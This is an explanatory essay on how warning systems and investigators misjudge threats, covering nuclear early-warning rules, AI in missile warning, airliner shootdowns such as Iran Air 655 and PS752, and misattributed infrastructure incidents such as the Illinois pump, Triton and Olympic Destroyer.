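This argument for "assured" warning holds only while people use the warning to take cover. According to Hayes, the theatre system mainly serves such passive defence, but it also supports active defence and attack operations. If bombing the wrong site does 300 units of harm and leaving a real launcher alone does 100, a report must be at least 75% likely to be right to justify bombing. A report with a 40% chance of being right would then justify sheltering but not bombing. Commanders need to know which standard a report met.

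The theatre and strategic warning systems share infrared satellites and a control station in Colorado, which sends their data over separate networks. A fault in the shared equipment could therefore disturb both kinds of warning at once. Hayes fears that an error in a regional conflict could spread within minutes through what is now a centralised global system, although the analysis cites no case of this.

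Hayes also objects to how often the instruction demands "unambiguous" information, and calls that expectation "likely often misleading if not delusional". The demand is more reasonable if it means that operators should hold back a strategic warning until the evidence is very strong. Even then the rule is incomplete, because the evidence may still be ambiguous when the time to decide runs out.

### Pressing the button twice

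In peacetime, an operator in the theatre system must take two separate actions to release a missile report, such as pressing the release button twice. Strategic Command calls this two-action release. Unlike the two-person rule, it does not require a second person. During a crisis or war, a site's commander may reduce the requirement to one action.

Two-action release, which requires an operator to press a button twice to send a report, protects against slips of the hand. It does little against mistakes of judgement, because the same person presses the button both times while looking at the same screen. Dropping the second press in a crisis probably saves only a moment, but tired and frightened operators are more likely to slip, and a mistaken report does the most damage when its recipients already expect an attack.

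Besides duplicate and miscategorized reports, the instruction defines two opposite errors. A "false report" is a released report of a missile event that did not happen or did not meet the criteria for release. A "mission failure" occurs when an operator does not release a report of an event that met the criteria. The operator's unit must correct a false report immediately by sending a cancellation message and opening a conference call. A missed report cannot be corrected once the missile has landed, which is probably why the instruction calls only this error a "failure". Operators who want to avoid a mission failure will send doubtful reports, which is the intent of "assured" warning.

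Neither definition covers intent. A crew that promptly reports a harmless test missile has done its job under both, even if someone higher in the chain of command mistakes the test for an attack. Strategic Command could therefore score very well on both measures without knowing how often it mistakes harmless events for attacks.

### What a second kind of sensor cannot do

The probability that a warning indicates an attack is the probability that a missile exists multiplied by the probability that an existing missile is part of an attack. Dual phenomenology raises the probability that the missile exists. Suppose that one in 1,000 real launches with a worrying flight path is an attack. Once infrared and radar have both confirmed a missile, it almost certainly exists, but the probability of attack is still only 0.1%. A third and a fourth sensor would barely change that probability. Evidence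 about purpose has to come from other sources, such as the number of missiles, their continuing paths, the political situation or a notice sent before the launch.

Sensors also have trouble identifying what a missile carries. Long-range missiles have mostly been nuclear, so it was clear what a launch meant. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 32 experts, reports that new, fast conventional weapons able to hit nuclear forces are eroding the separation between nuclear and conventional missiles. Even if two sensors worked perfectly and both confirmed an attack, the target could therefore mistake a conventional strike for a nuclear one.

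The American system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected a threat, according to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*. *An Example in Which System Integrity is Critical*, a book chapter on the launch process, stresses that no procedure requires the president to consider the sensor data. The two-sensor rule, known as dual phenomenology, therefore improves the evidence that reaches the president without limiting what the president can order.

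According to the chapter, most specialists think it unrealistic that anyone could corrupt the infrared and radar data in a coordinated way, since the two depend on different physics and technology. But other systems carry both sets of data to the decision-maker, and an error there could display an attack that neither sensor had detected. The false displays of 1979 and 1980 arose in this part of the system. Officers recognised them as false because they could also check the sensors directly, so the protection came from a separate route to the data as well as a second kind of sensor.

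### Does China wait for a second sensor?

China is developing what it calls an early warning counterstrike, in which it would launch missiles after detecting an attack but before the first warhead exploded. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars "probably can corroborate" the alert. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, concludes that the Chinese system would work much like the American and Russian ones if this is accurate. Those systems rely on dual phenomenology, meaning that two different types of sensor must detect an attack.

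Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, agree that China has both kinds of sensor, but think it probably has no firm rule that both must confirm an attack. They base this on Chinese military writing. A 2020 military textbook emphasises rapid response and hardly mentions false alarms. A 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical publications on AI found that their authors, unlike American military analysts, worried mostly about missing real events. More recently, a Chinese military university praised a missile-force research director for removing security measures that slowed down command and control. Chinese researchers do study false alarms, especially in infrared satellites, but they mostly propose technical fixes rather than rules that would slow the response.

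Some evidence points the other way. A 2021 article in the Chinese military's newspaper cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as a reason not to automate retaliation, and China's leader has joined an American president in affirming human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Richter and Tom say they cannot judge the question with high confidence. They list three things that would change their minds: evidence that combined sensor data is used only to advise commanders, evidence of separate assessments for each kind of sensor, and more discussion of false alarms among China's leaders.

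Their caution is justified, because a rule's absence from public sources is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. Strategic Command's instruction was not public for seven years, and the released version is still censored. If China had a strict two-sensor rule, its published research might look much as it does now. Korda's conclusion has a different weakness, since having two kinds of sensor does not prove that anyone has to wait for both.

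Richter and Tom's technical argument is stronger. Several Chinese studies aim to speed up missile recognition through sensor fusion, in which software combines measurements from many sensors into a single assessment. Fusion can reduce noise and keep working when one sensor fails. But commanders who see only the result may not be able to tell whether two sensors agreed or one outweighed the other.

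An invented example shows how combining sensor readings into one probability can go wrong. Suppose the odds of attack start at 1 to 999, and the software treats an infrared reading as 100,000 times more likely in an attack than otherwise. A radar that would detect nine out of ten real missiles detects nothing, which cuts the odds to about a tenth of what they were. The software still calculates a 91% chance of attack, which is correct if the infrared figure is correct. But if the satellite has picked up an unfamiliar reflection and the true figure is only 100, the chance of attack is 1%. A rule requiring both sensors to agree would not raise an alarm in either case. Such a rule wastes information when the software's estimates are good, but it protects against estimates that are badly wrong.

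No sensor rule would let China determine a missile's purpose. Richter and Tom cite a Chinese expert who argued that nobody can tell a nuclear Tomahawk cruise missile from a conventional one after launch. Cruise missiles and bombers also give off much less heat than ballistic missiles, so infrared satellites may not provide the first confirmation. Advance notice of tests would help. China notified the United States and France before it fired an unarmed intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024, but according to the U.S. Department of Defense it did not notify Japan or the Philippines. Korda notes that China has shown no interest in talks with the United States on a permanent notification arrangement.

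### Machine learning in the warning chain

American commanders are also interested in fusion. The head of Strategic Command told Congress in 2025 that AI would be "central" to modernising nuclear command systems, and Saltini and colleagues expect it to combine sensor data to reduce false alarms and confirm threats faster. Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT, argues for this in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Computers already do much of the processing of infrared and radar data, so AI should be compared with today's semi-automated system rather than with a careful human. A learning program could quickly compare a new signal with records of earlier launches. Long considers the added risk of an AI false alarm "likely modest" but gives no figures, and outsiders cannot check the claim because no current data are public on how many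 events the existing system detects and dismisses.

Long also suggests adding intelligence on an adversary's nuclear readiness and patrol patterns, which, unlike another radar, would provide evidence about intent. This evidence could mislead, since countries put their forces on alert when they fear an attack as well as when they plan one. If Russia raised its readiness in response to an American alert, an American program might treat that as evidence of Russian aggression.

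The main objection, made by Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023) in *Prove It Before You Use It*, is that missile launches are too rare to train such programs well. That is now too sweeping. According to Hayes, operators at one American base see between six and 20 missiles in a quiet shift, and recent wars have involved hundreds in a day. A program can learn from these to recognise a missile, but not a large nuclear attack, because none has ever happened. Shaw and colleagues therefore expect developers to need synthetic data (invented examples of attacks). These examples would depend on intelligence about foreign missiles and plans, and any mistakes in that intelligence would pass into the program.

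Unfamiliar conditions make this worse. Falcone and colleagues warn that a program trained too closely on known Russian and Chinese missiles might misclassify a new North Korean one. Shaw and colleagues propose a "multi-model rule", under which several distinct AI models vote on each warning, which would catch errors peculiar to one model. But if the developers trained all the models on the same invented attacks, the models could make the same mistake, and their agreement would be little more reliable than one model's result.

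A good record could also create false confidence. Because real attacks are so rare, a program will correctly answer "no attack" day after day, and its operators will come to trust it. But a program that could only answer "no attack" would also have been right every day about nuclear missile attacks on the United States, because there have been none. Falcone and colleagues add that an operator who sees only the verdict, and not the radar data behind it, is less likely to notice an error. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) extends the worry to AI in ordinary intelligence and conventional weapons systems, whose output may influence a nuclear decision without the leaders knowing that AI was involved.

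Supporters also hope that faster analysis will give leaders more time to think. Falcone and colleagues assume a 30-minute missile flight and subtract five minutes for launching a counterstrike, which leaves 25 for detection, assessment, communication and the president's decision. Whether a faster program would give the president more time to decide depends on the procedures around it, because commanders could use the saved minutes to act sooner. One panelist at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting argued that slowness can calm a crisis by giving diplomats time to talk.

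Falcone and colleagues would rather reduce the need for speed through a policy called "decide under attack", which the retired American admiral James Winnefeld proposed. The president could order a delayed strike and cancel it if the warning proved false. They say simulations suggest that hundreds of American land-based missiles would survive a first strike, so the United States could wait and still respond. Waiting would therefore do less harm if the attack were real, which raises the probability of attack needed to justify an immediate launch. It would also allow time to gather evidence that warning sensors cannot provide, such as whether any warheads have exploded. The policy's supporters acknowledge that an enemy might fake an attack convincingly on several systems, wait for the order, and then cut the communications needed to cancel it.

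## Airliners and friendly aircraft shot down by air defences

None of the false warnings of nuclear attack led anyone to fire. Air-defence crews, who protect ships, troops and cities against aircraft and missiles, have less time to decide and more freedom to shoot, and some of their mistakes have killed people. The best-documented cases are the shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988, a British jet in 2003 and a Ukrainian airliner in 2020. In such cases, a sensor can give a false reading, or a person or program can misclassify a correct one. Crews can also expect an attack so strongly that weak evidence convinces them, and they may have too little time to check.

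### Iran Air 655, July 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. The Airbus was on a routine flight to Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with Iranian fighters. Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks many targets at once and records what its sensors detect. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the recordings with what the crew believed and reported.

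| | Aegis recordings | Crew's beliefs and reports |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing steadily, above 12,000 feet at the decision to fire | Descending, at 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | 445 knots |
| Transponder | Mode III, which any aircraft can send | Mode II, with a code that Iranian F-14 fighters used |
| Course | Inside the 20-mile-wide airline corridor, 3 to 4 miles off its centre | Veering into an attack position |

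The radar worked well. The transponder error came from a separate console, which received replies from only one distance at a time. An operator selected the airliner's symbol as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The console's distance setting did not change as the symbol moved towards the ship, so the operator probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground at the airport, whose signal travelled unusually far in that day's atmospheric conditions. Aegis never linked the military code to the airliner, but the operator announced a possible F-14, and the crew kept using that label.

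The altitude error is harder to explain. A petty officer who relayed information to the ship's commanders gave correct figures until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, then began reporting that it was descending, although his console showed it climbing. Three other crew members supported the report, but Fogarty's investigation could not establish that they had concluded this independently. The ship's large display could not show altitude, and Captain Will Rogers was busy with a gun battle against Iranian speedboats. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats could have checked a console directly in front of him, but did not.

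Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist how trained people could report the opposite of what their screens showed. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit a story they have already accepted. The petty officer was sure that an F-14 was attacking, and an attacking fighter might well dive. This explanation is plausible, but the specialists arrived after the hearings had ended. The investigation also offered the simpler explanation that the petty officer, in the excitement, may have confused the aircraft's altitude with its range, which was falling all the time. The recordings cannot show which explanation is correct.

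The crew had good reasons to expect trouble. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. During fighting in April, an Iranian fighter had kept approaching an American ship despite warnings. Standing instructions also required crews to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy" until shown otherwise.

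That label poorly reflected the base rate. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, more than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the Gulf area, and the last confirmed Iranian air attack on a ship had been on 2 February. At that rate, roughly 20,000 airline flights had crossed the area since then. The gun battle made an attack more likely than on an ordinary morning, but there was no record of an Iranian F-14 bombing a ship. The captain of USS Sides, about 18 miles away, judged the aircraft harmless, partly because F-14s were poorly suited to attacking ships. That judgement was easier to make on Sides because the aircraft was not heading towards it.

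Much of the other evidence did little to distinguish an airliner from a fighter. An airliner bound for Dubai would have flown towards Vincennes, just as an attacking fighter would. The crew took the aircraft's silence as a bad sign, but some of the warnings went out on a military frequency to an "Iranian fighter", and the airline pilots were probably too busy after take-off to monitor the civilian distress frequency. A sailor looked for the flight in the airline schedule but, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, missed it partly because the room was dark, Dubai was in another time zone and the flight was late.

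Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. He had planned to shoot at 20 miles but held off because the ship had detected no fighter radar. The false reports that the aircraft was descending came in the last 20 to 30 seconds.

Senior officers disagreed about whether correct reports would have saved the airliner. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on Aegis. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that a climbing aircraft could still have attacked, and that without the F-14 label it would have remained an assumed enemy. Crowe had some interest in playing down the errors. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts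 that he had first told the public the plane was diving outside its corridor at over 500 miles an hour.

Crowe's argument still has some force, because correcting a false sign of attack does not show that a plane is an airliner. Live information from civilian air traffic controllers could have shown that. Crowe recommended a simpler safeguard, in which a senior officer confirms, just before firing, any report that changes the situation. On Vincennes this would have taken one look at a console and would at least have removed the last reason for haste.

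### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the United States and its allies used Patriot, a ground-based missile system, mainly against Iraqi ballistic missiles. Patriot batteries had no orders to shoot down aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. On the night of 22–23 March 2003, a battery in Kuwait fired at a target that its screen showed as one of these missiles. The target was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base, and both crew members died.

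The radar had tracked a real object, so the first failure was in classifying it. Patriot's computer identified missiles by their flight path and other features, including the lack of a reply identifying them as friendly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The Tornado's flight path met these criteria when it began descending towards the airfield. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

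A reply from the Tornado would have prevented the shootdown. Identification friend or foe, or IFF, sends a coded signal to an aircraft, whose transponder replies automatically. The battery was sending encrypted signals, known as Mode 4, but the Tornado did not reply. The inquiry concluded that its transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the crew no warning. The transponder had worked when ground staff tested it before the engines started.

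The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, which may have made the codes harder to obtain. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory cause. But if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder, Mode 1 would not have helped either.

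IFF can confirm that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply does not prove that it is hostile. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the American defence secretary, counted about 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days, and nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas protected by Patriot. If transponders had failed on 1% of the coalition flights, 410 friendly flights would not have replied, and only about 2% of the objects that did not reply would have been enemy missiles. The board found that IFF's Mode 4 had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and could not understand why nobody had made a determined effort to fix it.

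The board also blamed Patriot's operating philosophy. The system was largely automatic, and the Army trained its operators to trust the software. This made sense for a heavy missile attack, when people might react too slowly, but in Iraq friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

More human control would not necessarily have saved the Tornado, because the missile crew themselves decided to launch. They had about a minute to make that decision. Their training had taught them to recognise typical threats and react quickly, but not to spot false alarms. They also had no direct data link to headquarters, so they could see little of the surrounding air traffic. Operators in that position have little reason to disagree with the computer, even though they have authority over it.

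The Ministry of Defence thought that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the Patriot crew had waited for its flight path to change. But if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting could have killed them. Finding the broken transponder earlier would have been safer. The officer who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that a cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. There is no firm evidence that the Tornado responded to any IFF interrogation during its mission, so a test in the air would probably have revealed the fault. The Tornado's crew could then have used the existing procedures for returning without IFF.

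Besides the Tornado, a Patriot battery shot down an American fighter, killing its pilot, after the system classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* describes a third incident, in which a Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed the battery's radar. The fighter's pilot had mistaken the battery for an enemy one.

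### Ukraine International Airlines 752, January 2020

At about 2 a.m. on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops. Expecting retaliation, it put its air defences on the highest alert and moved mobile launchers around Tehran. Just over four hours later, one of these launchers shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 soon after take-off, killing all 176 people on board. Iranian officials blamed a technical fault and denied for three days that a missile had hit the plane.

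The Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020) traces the mistake to a misaligned radar. The launcher's crew had moved it and failed to realign the system with north, so everything on the screen appeared about 107 degrees clockwise from its true direction. The airliner was coming from the south-east, where the airport was, but the operator saw something coming from the south-west and heading towards Tehran. (The Iranian figures for the plane's course imply an error of 103 degrees, and Iran's final report gave 105, but the difference hardly matters here.)

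The alert had already made an attack seem more likely to the operator, and the misaligned radar seemed to confirm it. Most objects leaving an international airport are airliners, but the radar showed this one coming from the south-west, the direction of Iraq, from which the operator might have expected an American missile. According to Amir Ali Hajizadeh, the Iranian general in charge of the missile force, the air-defence network had already reported incoming cruise missiles several times that night. The operator mistook the airliner for one.

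According to the Iranian investigators' timeline, the operator tried to report the target to a coordination centre 25 seconds after detecting the plane, but the message never arrived. He launched a missile 45 seconds after detection and a second one half a minute later. The rules did not allow an operator to fire if he could not reach the centre and receive an order.

The centre could probably have helped. According to *Command and Control Failures*, a chapter of a Canadian government report, the centre had approved the flight's departure about 20 minutes earlier and had access to civilian radar data. Janes, a defence publisher, suggested that the centre might have noticed the alignment error if it had received the message.

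Canada disputes much of the Iranian account. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) accepts that the operator probably mistook the plane for a threat, and finds no evidence of a planned attack. But its investigators could not confirm that the operator had tried to contact the centre. Hajizadeh had suggested that jamming or a clogged network blocked the message, but the Canadians found no evidence of jamming. They also rejected the idea that a single operator was to blame. Another chapter, *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, states that Iran never showed what steps the operator took to check whether the target was civilian.

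Iran and Canada disagree about when the launcher began operating. Iran said that it moved at 4:54 a.m. and stayed on standby until five minutes before flight 752 took off. If so, flight 752 may have been the first airliner the operator saw on the misaligned radar. Canada thinks the launcher was probably operating throughout, while four other airliners left the same airport. In that case, the crew had let four similar targets pass, so the misalignment and the alert cannot fully explain the accident, and something else must have changed, perhaps the link to the centre.

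Canada and Iran both have a stake in how the shootdown is explained. Canada lost 55 citizens and was seeking reparations, and its claim that commanders missed several chances to notice the error is based largely on how air defences normally work. Iran had the witnesses and the recordings but published little to support its version, and workers bulldozed the crash site within hours.

A crew could have discovered the misalignment by checking where one known departing flight appeared on the screen. Iran could also have designed the launcher to fire only with a code from the centre, but an enemy could then have disabled the defence by jamming the link. Closing Tehran's airspace would have been the surest protection, because it did not depend on the radar, the operator or the link. Iranian officials instead rated the risk of misidentification as low and only required military approval for departures.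 The American aviation regulator had barred American airlines from the area two and a half hours before the crash, citing the danger of misidentification.

### USS Stark and the price of caution

Holding fire can also lead to deaths. On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate USS Stark with missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing members of its crew. The ship had not fired in its own defence. The attack was a mistake, as Iraq was at war with Iran and not with the United States.

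After the attack on the Stark, the United States revised its rules to make clear that captains did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. Fogarty listed that attack among the reasons for Rogers's decision to fire a year later, so the failure to recognise a real attack contributed to mistaking an airliner for an attacker.

The attack on the USS Stark was a good reason to take the danger of waiting seriously. If a captain considers losing the ship and shooting down an airliner equally bad, firing minimises expected harm when an attack is more than 50% likely. If losing the ship seems three times as bad, the threshold falls to 25%. But the memory of Stark does not make any particular aircraft more likely to be hostile, and a captain who lets it raise the estimated probability of attack as well as lower the threshold for firing has counted it twice.

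How risky it is to wait also depends on a ship's other defences. The airliner was covering about six miles a minute, and Rogers believed that the ship's missiles would become less effective inside ten miles. Vincennes had two close-in guns as its last protection against a missile, and one was out of order. An Iranian fighter could have launched a Maverick missile from 13 miles away, so Rogers had already accepted some risk by waiting. A ship with a more reliable last line of defence could have waited longer for evidence.

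In Iraq, Patriot's speed protected people on the ground. According to the Defense Science Board, batteries engaged all nine threatening ballistic missiles, with eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or casualties among coalition forces. Keeping the fast automatic response for ballistic missiles and requiring more checks for everything else might have saved the Tornado, but not the American fighter, which the system had classified as a ballistic missile.

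## Infrastructure failures blamed on hackers, and attacks taken for failures

An air-defence crew may have only a minute to judge what is on its screen, but investigators have months after a power grid or chemical plant stops to collect logs, take equipment apart and question the people who were there. Their early judgements were still wrong in some of these four incidents.

| Incident | First judgement | Later conclusion | Time taken |
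|---|---|---|---|
| Water pump, Illinois, 2011 | Russian hackers destroyed it | No sign of an intrusion | 13 days |
| Petrochemical plant, Saudi Arabia, 2017 | Equipment fault | Attack on the safety controllers | About two months |
| Winter Olympics, South Korea, 2018 | Attack, with clues pointing to North Korea | Attack by Russian military intelligence | A month to expose a forged clue, 32 months to criminal charges |
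| Blackout, Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Cause unknown, sabotage possible | Loss of voltage control, no sign of sabotage | Seven weeks to a government report, 11 months to the final European one |

### A Russian login in Illinois

In 2011 the American contractor Jim Mimlitz was on holiday in Russia when staff at the Curran-Gardner water district in Illinois asked for help. His company had helped set up the software that controls the district's pumps. He logged in by mobile phone, which left a Russian internet address in the system's logs. Five months later a pump burned out.

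A computer contractor examining the system noticed the address and reported it to the Environmental Protection Agency, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Sorry Vladimir, our bad*. The suspicion eventually reached the Illinois Statewide Terrorism and Intelligence Center, which issued a report headed "Public Water District Cyber Intrusion" on 10 November. By then the odd login had grown into a detailed story in which hackers had supposedly stolen passwords that a supplier kept for its customers and used them to burn out the pump, as RFE/RL recounts. Staff had noticed minor glitches for two or three months without suspecting a break-in, according to WaterWorld's *SCADA hack blamed for pump failure* (2011), and these now looked like early signs of one.

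The Christian Science Monitor's *Illinois utility targeted by cybersaboteurs* notes that sensitivity to cybersabotage had risen sharply since the discovery of Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged Iranian centrifuges.

ICS-CERT, the federal team responsible for incidents in industrial control systems, heard about the report only on 16 November. It obtained a log file but could not find support for the claim. Two days later the security consultant Joe Weiss published details of the leaked report on a blog and set off what Time's *Hackers Blow Up Illinois Water Utility…or Not* calls a media frenzy. The Department of Homeland Security publicly disputed the story on 22 November, according to Krebs on Security's *DHS Blasts Reports of Illinois Water Station Hack* (2011).

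By then ICS-CERT had sent people to the site to interview staff, inspect equipment and collect logs. Its *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011), dated 23 November, stated that neither ICS-CERT nor the FBI had found evidence of an intrusion or of stolen passwords. They had also found no "malicious or unauthorized traffic from Russia", though there had been authorised traffic from there. They still did not know why the pump had failed.

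The investigators in Illinois had seen Mimlitz's username beside a Russian IP address and assumed that somebody had stolen the password, according to the Associated Press (2011). Nobody called Mimlitz, who said in Wired's *Comedy of Errors Led to False 'Water-Pump Hack' Report*, "I could have straightened it up with just one phone call".

The call would have removed almost all of the login's value as evidence of an attack. Suppose that one in five intruders would connect through a Russian address, but only one in 1,000 innocent users would. The login is then 200 times as likely to come from an intruder as from an innocent user, a likelihood ratio of 200. Once Mimlitz confirms the trip, the ratio falls to about 1, because his login would be in the log whether or not anyone had attacked the pump.

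The five-month gap should also have raised doubts. Anyone who searches 22 weeks of logs for something strange will probably find it. If an innocent but odd-looking entry turns up in 5% of weeks, the chance of finding at least one in 22 weeks is 68%.

According to Reason's *DHS Spread False Report of Hacking of Water Pump*, a Senate inquiry after the public denial found that Homeland Security's intelligence office had privately passed the false account to Congress and the intelligence agencies. The department replied that the office makes no "analytical judgments" about the quality of its information, and that the report had succeeded in generating interest, according to the ACLU's *DHS Issued False ‘Water Pump Hack’ Report; Called It a ‘Success’*. Forwarding claims without judging their quality makes them look more official but no more likely to be true. Readers in Congress could not tell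 that the whole case rested on one line in a log.

### The Saudi plant that shut down twice

Engineers made the opposite mistake, taking an attack for a fault, at a petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. The plant had safety controllers, computers that shut down the process if pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. In June 2017 one of them stopped part of the plant. Julian Gutmanis, who helped investigate a later shutdown, described the response at a security conference in 2019. The manufacturer, Schneider Electric, studied logs and diagnostic data from the controller and fixed what it believed was a mechanical problem. The plant then resumed operation.

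On 4 August several controllers shut the plant down again. This time investigators also examined the workstation engineers use to program the controllers, and found malware disguised as a tool for reading the controllers' logs. The security company FireEye reported in December 2017 that the malware, which it named Triton, could rewrite the instructions inside the controllers. An attacker could use it to stop the safety system from acting in an emergency.

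FireEye thought the intruders had shut the plant down by accident. Each controller contains redundant processors that check one another's output, and the intruders' code failed the check. The controller then safely stopped the process, as it should after an internal error. The attack had therefore caused a real malfunction, which triggered the shutdown. An engineer who asked only whether the controller had malfunctioned would have correctly concluded that it had, and missed the attack.

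It was reasonable to diagnose the first shutdown as an ordinary fault, because safety systems often stop plants for ordinary reasons and nobody had yet publicly reported malicious software aimed at them. The second shutdown was harder to explain that way because it involved several controllers at once. A problem with a shared power supply or a bad software update could also have caused that, but either would have left its own signs for engineers to find.

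Gutmanis also described warnings that the plant had missed, including antivirus alerts and unusual remote connections. These were on the plant's computers and network, while the June examination concentrated on the controller. Copying the workstation's contents before restarting would have cost little compared with a day's lost production. As it was, the intruders had another two months inside a system meant to prevent explosions and toxic leaks.

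### A forged clue at the Winter Olympics

During the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang on 9 February 2018, the stadium's Wi-Fi and the official website failed, and some spectators could not print their tickets. The organisers confirmed two days later that it was an attack. The next day, Cisco's research group Talos published an analysis of the program responsible, which it called Olympic Destroyer. The program used stolen passwords belonging to the organisers' staff to spread, deleted backups and left computers unable to start, a combination that no fault or bad update would produce.

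The code gave much weaker evidence of who had written it. Researchers found resemblances to programs by North Korean, Chinese and Russian groups. The most impressive match was in the "Rich header", a block of data that Microsoft's programming tools write into a file to record which versions of the tools its author used. Olympic Destroyer's header was identical to one in a destructive program by Lazarus, a North Korean group. Few programmers look at this header, so the match seemed to be good evidence that Lazarus had written Olympic Destroyer.

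Researchers at the security company Kaspersky then compared the header with the rest of the file. The header indicated that the author had used tools from the late 1990s, but the program contained an error message referring to a component that those tools did not yet use. The two could not both be genuine, so Kaspersky concluded in March that somebody had copied the header from the Lazarus program. Kaspersky is a Russian company and might have preferred some conclusions to others, but other researchers could check the contradiction in the file.

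Such a planted clue is called a false flag. As long as analysts believe nobody would bother to copy a header, they treat a match as strong evidence against its apparent owner. Once they know the header was copied, the match suggests that North Korean programmers were not responsible, because they would have had little reason to forge their own signature. A double bluff is possible but unlikely. Exposing the forgery still left many other suspects.

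The case against Russia rested on other evidence. Michael Matonis, then at FireEye, traced the servers behind booby-trapped documents sent to Olympic targets and found a connection to an internet domain that the FBI had linked to intrusions into American state election systems in 2016. In October 2020 the US Department of Justice charged six officers of Russian military intelligence, members of the unit known as Sandworm, with this attack and others. Russia also had a motive, because its athletes could not compete under their own flag after a doping scandal. No court has tested the charges, but server records and the American investigation are stronger evidence than a resemblance between two programs. The forgery also makes it easier to understand why CERT Polska would not blame Sandworm for the attack in Poland based on similar software.

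### Evidence of intent and evidence of authorship

Intent and authorship call for different kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Was it deliberate and hostile? | Who did it? |
|---|---|---|
| Access logs | Good if they show commands that nobody had permission to give | Names an account or address, which an intruder may have borrowed |
| Code | Very strong if the program has no harmless use | Weak if based on resemblance, since others can copy it |
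| Physical damage | Good if it shows tools or disabled safeguards, poor if ordinary wear could look the same | Usually weak |
| Timing | Good if the failure coincides with an event an attacker would choose | Weak, since many people share working hours |
| Motive | Raises the probability of an attack, but cannot show that one occurred | Narrows the list, but also helps someone choose whom to frame |
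| Intelligence, such as intercepted messages | Can reveal a plan or an order | Potentially the strongest, but outsiders can rarely check it |

The Illinois center treated a Russian address as proof of hostility, but an address is at most a hint about who acted, not whether they meant harm. Examining the pump could not have established intent either, because a motor that burns out from being switched on and off too often looks much the same whoever did the switching.

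The Triton case shows that an internet address is much stronger evidence of who was responsible when it is specific and other evidence supports it. In October 2018 FireEye linked the intrusion to a government research institute in Moscow. It had found an address registered to the institute in activity connected with the attack, along with signs that a person with ties to the institute had tested related software. FireEye also said that the intruders' activity matched Moscow working hours, but this was its weakest evidence, since Moscow and Saudi Arabia are in the same time zone. It conceded that employees might have acted without the institute's approval, though it thought this unlikely. In 2022 the US Department of Justice made public an indictment accusing one of the institute's employees of causing both shutdowns, including the one that engineers had put down to a mechanical fault.

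As in Poland, the attackers can remain unidentified long after it is clear that an attack was deliberate. Saboteurs cut power to part of Berlin for five days in early 2026. Months later, Knight (2026) reported in *El enigma del Grupo Volcán* that nobody knew who they were. The suspects ranged from environmental extremists to the far right and people working for Russia. These groups would have very different motives, so motive was little help in identifying the saboteurs without other evidence.

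### How Spain looked for a saboteur

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. According to the Spanish government, 15 gigawatts of generation, about 60% of what Spain was using, had disappeared within five seconds. Ara's *Red Eléctrica rules out a cyberattack* (2025) reported that the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, ruled out a cyberattack the next day, but Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez refused to. Spain's cybersecurity institute had not ruled out a coordinated attack either, according to El Cronista's *Corte de luz masivo en España* (2025).

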